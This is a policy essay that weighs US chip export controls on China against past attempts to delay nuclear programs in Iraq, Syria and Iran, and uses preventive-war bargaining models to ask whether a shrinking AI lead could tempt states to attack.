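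Price data would also help. If a restricted chip sells for 50 percent more in China than in Singapore, a fixed budget buys a third fewer chips in China. By the same rule of thumb, that would delay a company by two to four months. The most useful records are private. They cover how much compute each Chinese model took to train and which training runs companies cancelled for lack of chips. With those records, an analyst could compare Chinese and American models that used equal compute and see how much of the lag remained. If most of the lag remained, chips would not be its main cause.

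### Whether the controls postponed China's rise, slowed it or sped it up

The controls have probably delayed the best Chinese models by a few months. Their total lag has mostly stayed below eight months, so a delay of a year or more is unlikely, but the shortage of chips and the companies' own announcements suggest that the controls have caused some delay.

Until mid-2026, the controls' effect looked more like a one-time delay than a lasting slowdown. A lasting slowdown should have kept widening China's lag, but the lag stayed level and then shrank. Alternatively, the controls may have slowed China while distillation, smuggling and rental made up for it. Washington and the American companies are now trying to close all three routes at once, which should help test the two explanations. If the lag stays near five months through 2027, the shortage of chips mattered less than supporters of the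 controls believe. If it grows from five months to nine in a year, China's pace will have slowed, because it will have covered only eight months of American progress in twelve.

The controls may have limited how widely China can use its AI more than they have limited the quality of its best model. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) argues that they have kept China from exporting its chips, because domestic customers take everything Chinese factories can make. CNAS favours strict controls, but the long waiting lists inside China support this claim. The shortage limits the spread of Chinese models less, since anyone abroad can download an open-weight model and run it on American chips.

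The controls have also increased demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba, for example, has decided to train AI models on them, and its engineers will now have to find and fix the problems that kept customers loyal to Nvidia. However, Beijing was already pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so the controls explain only part of the increase.

The chip controls created extra demand for Chinese chips, but that doesn't automatically increase production. SMIC was already running near full capacity, and it still can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Washington began trying to keep those machines out of China during the first Trump administration, before the main chip controls. So far the limits on tools seem to have mattered more than the extra demand, given how far Huawei remains behind Nvidia in total output. That would change if Chinese companies learned to make the machines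 themselves, because the extra demand would then help them expand faster.

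## What delaying nuclear programs bought

The American chip controls are only four years old, and the records that would show their full effect are private. Governments have been trying to delay nuclear weapons programs since 1942, and historians now know how several of those attempts turned out.

A country that wants a bomb can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that powers a bomb, from under 1 percent to about 90 percent. It usually takes thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Producing this material is the slowest part of most programs, so attackers usually target the reactor or the centrifuges.

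### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. France at first said it was willing to rebuild the reactor but never did. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count Iraq's loss of a critical supplier as an indirect benefit of the raid.

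Iraq continued its nuclear work without France. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the raid. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises her argument, adds that Iraq's nuclear work lacked direction and that Osirak was poorly designed for making weapons material. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons program that relied on enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, he committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money. The program was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb.

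Nobody knows how long Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb, because nobody knows when Iraq would have built one without the raid. If Saddam had already decided to build a bomb, losing the reactor probably set him back years. But Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid led him to start trying, in which case it may have brought a bomb closer.

The 1991 Gulf War ended the program before anyone could tell which side was right. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Coalition aircraft bombed some nuclear sites but missed others because, as Fuhrmann and Kreps point out, the coalition did not know which facilities existed or where they were. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled the secret program only after Iraq's defeat. Keeping Iraq from restarting it took years of sanctions and inspections, and the United States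 and Britain bombed Iraq again in 1998.

The Gulf War, which Israel could not have foreseen, might have changed an observer's verdict on the Osirak raid from failure in 1990 to success in 1992. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war, later thanked an Israeli general for making the coalition's job easier. A nuclear-armed Iraq would indeed have been much harder to drive out of Kuwait. But the argument assumes that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had left the reactor alone, which Braut-Hegghammer disputes.

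Other governments made little use of the ten years between the raid and the war. No new agreement limited Iraq's program, and international inspectors who visited its declared sites did not discover its secret work. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can force a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, a description that fits Iraq in the 1980s well.

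### Stuxnet

Iran chose enrichment, with its main plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, would have had to reach them on a removable drive. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes one of its attack sequences. For 15 minutes the worm drove the centrifuges towards 1,410 turns a second, about the speed at which their aluminium rotors break apart. After about 27 days it slowed them towards a standstill for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days it repeated the cycle. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators.

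In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at an enrichment plant that had 8,692 at its peak. Up to 10 percent of the machines could break in an ordinary year, so this was roughly 14 months' worth of normal breakage in a much shorter time. Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose that winter and stayed at the higher level. Albright and colleagues concluded that the Stuxnet computer worm failed if its aim was to destroy the whole plant, but may have succeeded for a while if the aim was to set Iran back without being noticed.

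The broken machines alone can't have caused a long delay. In August 2010, six cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) were still idle. If Stuxnet kept them idle for nine months, Iran lost one to two months of output, depending on how many of the other machines would have been running. Officials in the Obama administration privately estimated the setback at 18 months to two years. If they were right, Stuxnet must have done other harm, perhaps by making engineers distrust their instruments and hold back on expansion. Iran needed more uranium gas in 2010 than before to get the same output, and it briefly stopped the whole plant that November. Both may be signs of such harm, but Albright and colleagues could not tell whether Stuxnet caused either.

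Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) is more sceptical. It finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version of Stuxnet was neither very effective nor well timed. The worm may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran had more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after discovering it.

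The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, says that at best Stuxnet "produced only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Cato notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This increase rules out a long stoppage, but it doesn't prove that Stuxnet had no effect, because the stockpile might have grown faster without it.

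The sabotage was also meant to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran, and Israel did not do so until 2025. If Stuxnet contributed to that restraint, its effect on Israel mattered far more than a few months of lost enrichment, but Israeli leaders also had other reasons to wait.

### Sanctions and the 2015 agreement

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, and the United States and Europe greatly tightened their restrictions on its oil and banks in 2012. Iran kept building, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as in late 2009. The sanctions did more to make Iran bargain than to slow its program. The governments that imposed them could also lift them, but could not repair broken centrifuges.

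In November 2013 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to freeze parts of its program while they negotiated. The final agreement followed in July 2015. Iran cut its centrifuges to about 6,100 for ten years, kept no more than 300 kilograms of uranium at or below 3.67 percent enrichment for 15 years, removed the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium, and accepted much closer inspection. In return it got relief from sanctions.

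Negotiators measured the result by breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The agreement raised this from two or three months to at least a year. If Iran had tried to build a bomb, inspectors would probably have noticed early enough for other governments to respond.

Critics objected that the agreement, too, only bought time, because its limits would expire. Inspectors had found Iran in compliance, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, hoping for better terms. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year and began to exceed them in mid-2019.

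Iran enriched uranium faster after further sabotage. After the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent and reduced inspectors' access. After an explosion at Natanz in April 2021, Iran began enriching to 60 percent. By 2024 American officials thought its breakout time was down to a week or two.

Counting the interim deal, negotiation held Iran's program back for about five and a half years, from early 2014 to mid-2019. The limit on centrifuge numbers would have lasted until around the start of 2026 if both sides had kept to the agreement. Its supporters had hoped to use those years to negotiate longer limits, but had barely started when the United States withdrew. The critics were right that the agreement would not prevent an Iranian bomb forever, but the policy that replaced it delayed the program for less time and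 ended in war.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs built to hit underground targets. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's known enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Official estimates of how long the strikes delayed the program ranged from months to many years, though Trump said the program had been obliterated. After more strikes in 2026, the Israeli military analyst Ron Ben-Yishai gave another estimate in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026).

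| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary report | June 2025 | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | June 2025 | Months until Iran could run some centrifuges again |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Many years |
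| Pentagon | July 2025 | One to two years |
| Ben-Yishai | June 2026 | Three to five years |

Estimates of the delay differ partly because they refer to different activities. Iran could get a few centrifuges running again within months but still need years to rebuild its large plants. The governments that ordered the strikes also had an interest in high estimates, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had little confidence in its own early estimate.

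None of the estimates established what had happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, estimates Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day the bombing began, and can't establish where it is now. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. If Iran still has access to the stock, it could enrich enough for a bomb in weeks with a few hundred modern centrifuges at a hidden site. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but the stock it had built up over two decades of enrichment may have survived.

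Iran may also have a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It told the IAEA about the site on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. According to Reuters, the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first strikes. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists Trump's aims, which ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) calls preventing a bomb the main reason for the attack. Trump had told Congress in February that Iran had restarted its nuclear program, which was hard to reconcile with his claim to have obliterated it. Without inspections,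 outsiders could not check either statement. The second attack therefore shows that an attacker who can't see what is left may strike again without waiting to find out, but it doesn't show that Iran had recovered in eight months.

The war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son replaced him and the government survived. In June the two sides reached a preliminary deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States was to waive sanctions, which immediately let Iran sell its oil freely. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and American intelligence analysts then judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

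By August, officials and experts were telling Jakes that the war might have slowed Iran's program but had not stopped it, and that Iran seemed to have kept enough uranium for up to ten bombs. In September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. Iran now cites such threats as its reason for keeping inspectors out. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that the Bushehr power station is the only site the IAEA has inspected since the June 2025 war.

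The strikes may have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but they also left other governments knowing much less about it. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium before June 2025. The United States is now offering up to $20 million for information about the program.

### What the cases have in common

Fuhrmann and Kreps began studying attacks on nuclear programs after Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. They collected every case since 1941 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities, along with cases in which a government seriously considered a strike but decided against it. They used statistics to find what makes an attack likely. To judge whether attacks work, they compared the results of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, separating peacetime raids from wartime ones.

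Peacetime attacks on nuclear programs delayed them only modestly. Wartime attacks delayed them even less, because the strikes often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime finding rests on just two cases, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Iraqi case is disputed.

Attacks on nuclear programs worked best long before the target was close to a bomb, when they were hardest to justify under international law. Strikes on chip plants have the same problem in Choussat's model.

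In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected strikes on Iran to achieve less than those on Iraq and Syria, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild without foreign help. The search for the Isfahan plant and the missing uranium suggests they were right about the secrecy. They also thought an attack unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the following year, which fits their finding that such attacks usually follow earlier fighting.

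Delay sometimes led to a settlement. Iran accepted limits in 2013, and North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 after the United States had considered bombing its reactor. Each country still had a working program to trade, and the United States had something to offer in return. Neither settlement lasted, but both gained more time than the sabotage of Natanz did. North Korea kept its freeze for eight years while secretly working on enrichment, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

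In other cases the delay outlasted the regime that wanted the weapon. During the Second World War, Norwegian commandos wrecked the only plant supplying heavy water to Germany's nuclear program. Germany repaired it within months, so the Allies bombed it, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water. Germany surrendered in 1945 without a working reactor. Syria never rebuilt the reactor it lost in a 2007 raid, and its government fell in 2024. That raid is probably the best example of a single strike that was enough, but Syria had relied on North Korean help and was soon caught up in a civil war. The attackers gained from the fall of both regimes, but they had been trying to bring down only Germany's.

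When the target kept its government, its experts and its reasons for wanting a bomb, the attackers usually had to strike again. The attacks on Iran escalated from a computer worm to assassinations, then to 12 days of bombing and finally to a much larger war. Each step did more damage than the last, but by late 2026 Iran's uranium was far closer to weapons grade than in 2015, and inspectors knew less about the program.

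### Where AI differs

Nuclear programs move slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. Negotiators took 20 months to turn the interim deal with Iran into the final agreement. The chip controls have probably delayed the best Chinese models by only a few months, so a similar negotiation would last several times as long as the delay. Waiting for the rival's government to fall is even less promising. A government with a 5 percent chance of falling each year has about a 40 percent chance of falling during a ten-year delay, but less than a 3 percent chance during a six-month delay.

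A month of delay can also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI advances faster. An AI system that arrives a year late may already be outclassed, whereas a bomb is still enough to deter an invasion even if it takes ten extra years to build.

Commercial demand makes AI harder to restrict than uranium enrichment. Iran's enrichment plants had almost no customers, and according to AP, even the reactor at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium. By giving up enrichment, Iran would have lost prestige and security but very little business. Companies all over the world use AI chips, and firms such as Nvidia want to keep selling them in China. Governments that restrict AI must resist pressure from their own companies, and the rival can pay for much of its program with ordinary commercial revenue.

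AI software is also easier to save than uranium. Iran's stockpile shows that the product of years of work can survive the loss of the machines that made it. A trained model can also outlast its machines, and its owner can copy it to another country in hours, while Iran has a fixed amount of uranium and has to move it by road. A strike on a data centre would probably destroy no knowledge if the owner kept backups. But the rival would still need chips to run its models, as Iran still needs centrifuges to finish enriching its uranium, so compute remains a better target than the models.

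The biggest difference is that China has nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear programs are relatively rare, even against countries without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's program in 1963 and 1964 but held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. When sabotage failed to stop Iran, the United States and Israel could turn to bombing without fear of nuclear retaliation. No country could bomb China today with the same confidence.

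A state that wanted to damage a Chinese or American AI program would therefore be more likely to use something like Stuxnet. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because they do harm without starting the war that both sides fear. But he concludes from Stuxnet that they are difficult to carry out and add only marginally to the power of a strong state over a weak one. China and the United States are much better able to defend and repair their computers than Iran was in 2009, and even Iran may have lost no more than two months of output from the broken centrifuges.

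## Whether a fading lead makes preventive attack tempting again

A state that slows a determined rival without stopping it can expect its lead to shrink eventually. If it believes being overtaken would be a disaster, it may decide to attack while it is still stronger. The campaign against Iran's nuclear program began with a computer worm and grew into a war, so measures short of war don't always replace force and may only put off the decision to use it.

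Political scientists explain many preventive attacks by the commitment problem. A rising state may want to promise not to exploit its future strength, to avoid an attack today, but its rival knows it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Ukraine, which might gain from giving up some territory for a ceasefire but, without security guarantees, could not be sure that Russia wouldn't try to take more in a few years.

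### A model of the decision

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, also did much of the early work on the commitment problem. The model below follows Robert Powell's later version in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide something valuable every year, such as territory or trade. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the war destroys a fifth of it. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year and a 30 percent chance in any later year. Both states value each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, so this year accounts for a tenth of the value of the present and future.

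If the declining state fights now, it can expect 80 percent × 70 percent, or 56 percent of the total, and the rising state can expect 24 percent. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40. But next year their positions reverse. The rising state could then expect 56 percent from a war, so it would no longer settle for 40 and would offer the declining state only 24 percent, which is all that state could expect from a war. If the declining state waits, it can get at most all of this year's value plus 24 percent of the rest, or 31.6 percent of the total. It fights now because that is less than the 56 percent it can expect from war.

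In general, let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, q its chance next year, c the share of value that war destroys, and d the value of each year relative to the one before. The declining state fights if

(1 − c)(p − dq) > 1 − d.

The left side is the compensation it needs this year to wait, as a share of the total. The right side is the most it can be given this year, which is 10 percent in the example.

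| How power shifts | Compensation needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 70 to 30 percent in one year | 34.4 percent | War now |
| From 70 to 50 percent, then to 30 | 20 percent | War now |
| From 70 to 30 percent in steps of 5 points | 9.2 percent or less | Peace |
| No change for three years, then from 70 to 30 percent | 5.6 percent, then 34.4 | War three years later |
| From 70 to 30 percent in one year, but war destroys 77 percent of all value | 9.9 percent | Peace |

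Postponing the sudden fall only delays the war, because the declining state faces the same choice just before the fall. The delay still brings three years of peace, in which the rival's government or the technology might change. Slowing the fall enough can prevent the war altogether. With these figures, the fall must take at least six years, so halving its pace is not enough.

Even then, when the declining state's chance first drops by five points, the rising state has to give it 92 percent of that year's value to keep the peace. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China conceding so much in a dispute over AI.

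### Slowing a shift in power

Sabotaging a training run resembles the postponed fall in the table, because the rival's progress later resumes at its old pace. A lasting limit on chip supplies is more like the fall in small steps. This is a reason to prefer chip controls to sabotage even if both gain the same number of months. But the limit has to hold while the rival catches up. If China suddenly learned to make all the chips it needed, or Washington lifted the controls all at once, several years of gradual change could give way to an abrupt shift. An intelligence explosion might also make the shift abrupt, however well the controls worked.

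In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a formal model to show that sanctions can slow shifts in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. They conclude that a government should judge sanctions against what would have happened without them, not by whether the rival ends up stronger than it was at the start. By that standard, chip controls could succeed even if China caught up in ten years, provided that without them it would have caught up in two and the United States would have attacked to prevent it. But this defence fits almost any result short of war, so a supporter of controls needs separate evidence that war was likely without them.

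Trade barriers may also discourage conflict without slowing anyone's rise. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, adapt Powell's model to trade wars between a rising power and a declining one. Barriers give the declining power less reason to start a trade war, because they shrink the market the winner would capture and because a trade war would destroy the chance to gain from removing them later. Liu and Wen argue that the United States lost some of this restraint after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and barriers fell. In their main model the rising power keeps the barriers up, so the result doesn't carry over directly to American controls on China. It does suggest that the prospect of selling chips to China again could help discourage conflict.

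Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, models shifts in power that continue for any number of periods and finds that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. The example above gives a similar result if the states care more about the future. If they value each year at 98 percent of the year before, this year accounts for only 2 percent of total value. The declining state needs 5 percent of total value to accept even a five-point fall, so it fights.

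This war might happen even if the rising state were more generous and never asked for more than it could win by force. The declining state can win 56 percent of the total value by fighting today. After eight falls of five points, the rising state could win 56 percent of what remained, which is worth about 48 percent of today's total. The two claims add up to 104 percent, so no division can satisfy both. If the decline stopped after one fall, they would add up to only 83 percent. A government that counts on a gradual shift to keep the peace therefore has to consider how far the shift will eventually go.

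### When skill at limited conflict backfires

The political scientist Peter Schram uses the word "hassling" for limited, destructive operations meant to blunt a rival's rise so that the two states can keep bargaining. Stuxnet and Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor are examples. In a summary of Schram's later work, Liu and Wen explain that hassling can resolve the commitment problem by slowing the shift in power. It also costs less than a preventive war.

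Schram (2020), however, finds in *When Deterrence Fails* that if a state becomes known for its skill at hassling, its rivals may take more risks, and the state can end up worse off than if it had been less skilled.

In the model, the rising state decides how much to invest in something that will make it stronger, such as a nuclear program. Its opponent can then accept the investment, hassle, or go to war. The rising state can see its opponent's weapons and past operations, but it doesn't know everything the opponent can do or how willing it is to use limited force, so it can't be sure how much it can invest before provoking a war.

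In one of Schram's examples, there is an 80 percent chance that the opponent finds hassling easy. The table shows what happens when the opponent visibly improves its ability to hassle, with payoffs scaled so that the whole prize is worth 1.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's investment | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20 percent |
| Opponent's payoff if hassling comes easily to it | 0.45 | 0.40 |
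| Opponent's payoff if hassling doesn't | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Before the improvement, even the more skilled opponent goes to war once the rising state's investment passes 0.675. The rising state could gain only an extra 0.05 by investing up to that point, which is not worth a 20 percent chance of war with the less skilled opponent. After the improvement, the more skilled opponent hassles so well that it prefers hassling to war until the investment passes 0.825. The possible gain is then large enough that the rising state accepts the risk of war with the less skilled opponent.

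A state can also lose by becoming easier to predict. If a rival isn't sure whether the state will respond with a bombing raid or an invasion, it may hold back to be safe. Once the rival sees that raids are easy for the state, threats of invasion become less convincing, and the rival can invest more without fear of war. But getting better at hassling doesn't always hurt the state. According to Schram, a state that could ruin every rival program with almost no effort might discourage rivals from starting one, though such skill would be hard to achieve.

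Schram's main historical example is Operation Desert Fox, a four-day American bombing campaign against Iraqi weapons facilities in 1998, launched after Saddam Hussein turned away weapons inspectors. Schram argues that its success taught Saddam to expect another round of air strikes, rather than an invasion, if he kept the inspectors out. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, which he considered less dangerous than letting inspectors reveal Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In a recording from before the 2003 invasion, one of his advisers predicted that the Americans would use air strikes instead of troops.

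The recording is better evidence than the interview, since a prisoner may want to make his decisions look sensible. Iraq also readmitted inspectors in late 2002, when an invasion looked likely, which fits Schram's claim that the threat of war restrained Saddam more than the threat of bombing. But the attacks of September 2001 had made Americans much more willing to invade, and Saddam could not have learned that from Desert Fox. Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at limited strikes.

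Applied to AI, the theory suggests that an American reputation for cyberattacks could lead China to expect sabotage rather than war if it made an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, so it might go further than it otherwise would. This effect is probably small between nuclear powers, because their threats of full-scale war against each other are already not very believable. It could be larger for a country without nuclear weapons that would otherwise fear invasion.

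### Preventive war in the laboratory

Historical cases are hard to compare, so Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem by having people play a bargaining game. The game has two stages, each with a prize of one unit. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining player a share, which the declining player can accept or fight. A fight ends the game and costs both players, and a lottery decides who gets the whole two units. The lottery favours the declining player in the first stage and the rising player in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so the game excludes wars that begin because each side fears an attack by the other.

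If P is the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage and C is the cost of fighting, theory predicts war whenever

2P − C > 1.

The reason is that the rising player can offer at most the whole of the first prize, and won't need to offer any of the second. If P is 80 percent and C is 0.3, the declining player expects 1.3 from fighting at once and at most 1 from peace. If C is 0.7, fighting is worth only 0.9, so a large enough offer of the first prize can prevent a war.

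Players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage. But the results for these versions of the game differed much less than the theory predicts. Some players avoided wars that are inevitable under the theory, and others fought without a good reason.

In further versions of the experiment, the researchers let players exchange messages before each round, or kept the same pairs together so that they could build reputations. Both changes led to fewer preventive wars. Conflict was more likely when the cost of fighting was low, and very high costs almost eliminated preventive wars, provided that the rising player made a large enough offer in the first stage.

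The experiment suggests that hotlines and repeated summits could help, since communication helped even though nobody could enforce what the players said. It is weaker evidence about how leaders would behave when the losing side might not survive. Abbink and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, who found evidence of more preventive war when players gave the future more weight. That result supports the theory's prediction about long-term decline, and it is a concern for AI because leaders may believe the whole future is at stake.

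### What leaders believe about AI

Burdette and Demelash apply the theory directly to AGI. Their work also appeared under the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, sets out the four variables they use:

- how large and fast leaders expect the shift in power to be, and how long they expect it to last
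- how well a preventive attack would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, including demands the rival might make once it is stronger.

The worked model includes the first three in some form. The fall from p to q is the expected shift, c is the cost, and the model assumes that an attack can settle the contest for good. It also assumes that the rising state will exploit its strength, but real leaders have to judge whether it would.

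Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios for how these pressures might lead to an attack and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

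Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe AI could become powerful. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because teaching leaders how much AI could change the world may also make them more willing to go to war over it. Leaders who learned this only at the last moment might be even more dangerous, since they would have less time to consider alternatives.

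Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues, with good reason, that first-mover advantages are uncertain and easy to overstate. Modern armed forces already have to fight in ways that deny an enemy easy victories, which would limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Leaders who accept this argument have much less reason to strike, but a single government that rejects it could still attack.

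Unlike war in Powell's model, attacks on data centres wouldn't settle the contest, because the rival could rebuild. Late in the race, even a large attack would gain three years at most. Suppose being overtaken would reduce a country's welfare by 5 percent every year. A three-year delay would then prevent a loss equal to 15 percent of one year's welfare. Suppose also that the country's whole future is worth ten years of present welfare, and that nuclear war would destroy 90 percent of that, or nine years' worth. On these assumptions, the attack is worth making only if it adds less than 1.7 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war.

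Leaders who expected to lose 80 percent a year if overtaken, perhaps because they thought their country would no longer be independent, could accept an added risk of up to 27 percentage points for the same delay. Two governments could see the same intelligence about a rival's progress and reach opposite decisions.

### How the timing affects the temptation

A lead with a known end date is especially dangerous. For example, if both governments know that China will stop needing American chips in 2030, the temptation to attack is greatest just before then. Peace can last longer when the date is uncertain. In the worked model, suppose the declining state's chance of winning might drop suddenly from 70 to 30 percent in any year, but neither side knows when. The declining state will wait as long as the chance of a drop in the next year is below about 15 percent. A yearly risk of 15 percent compounds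 to about 80 percent over ten years, so the state may well be overtaken without attacking ever having been better than waiting.

New intelligence could quickly end this restraint. If spies reported, even wrongly, that a rival was months from superintelligence, the estimated chance of a sudden fall might jump from 10 percent to 60. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure of their rivals' abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer for that reason. If so, a measure that slows a rival and drives its work into secrecy could raise the risk of war by prolonging that period. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger, because it encourages countries to neglect safety and security.

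The temptation to attack is also likely to be strongest when an attack would achieve the least, because strikes on nuclear programs and chip plants work best early. That should discourage an attack, but frightened leaders may go ahead despite poor odds if they think it is their last chance.

While milder measures still work, a government can use them to delay its rival again and has little reason to risk war. But if it has used its best cyber weapons, and the rival has fixed its weaknesses and found other suppliers, force may be the only option left to delay it further. A government that wants to avoid that position should keep some milder measures in reserve, although these may stop working anyway as the rival improves its security.

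A rival can make an attack less attractive by protecting its program, for example with the kind of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. Building that resilience gradually is safer than starting late, because an opponent that sees the defences going up may attack before they are finished.

The threat of retaliation deters missile strikes better than covert attacks. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a government may not be able to tell who was behind a cyberattack, an assassination or an act of sabotage, and so may not know whom to punish. There is much less doubt about who launched a missile strike. The threat of retaliation should therefore push a state tempted to attack towards covert methods, which are less likely to start a war but also unlikely to remove its fear of being overtaken.

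Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason against an open attack. In the worked model, they raise c, the share of value that war destroys, and if c reaches about 77 percent, even the sudden fall doesn't cause a war. They also make falling behind less disastrous, because a weaker state can still deter an invasion. If AI reduced the declining state's chance of winning only from 70 to 60 percent, a c of 38 percent would be enough to keep the peace.

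Fearon thinks a planned first strike on a nuclear rival is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed, because few leaders would see enough to gain. He worries more about a crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side may fear the other is about to strike. A dispute over Taiwan could produce such a crisis whether or not anyone intended to fight over AI. If one side believed it was about to lose the AI race, it would have an extra reason not to back down.

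### Which side is tempted

Preventive war theory usually describes a strong state that fears a weaker one's rise. In the AI race, either side could face decline. The United States is the declining state if its lead is running out, but if it is about to turn that lead into a decisive advantage, China's position is about to collapse.

Slowing China can therefore make the United States less tempted to attack and China more tempted. Suppose the two countries start with equal chances of winning a war, and American restrictions let the United States pull so far ahead in a year that China's chance falls to 10 percent. With the same c and d as before, China would need 33 percent of total value as compensation for waiting, but only 10 percent is available. A measure that only kept the two countries level would not create this problem.

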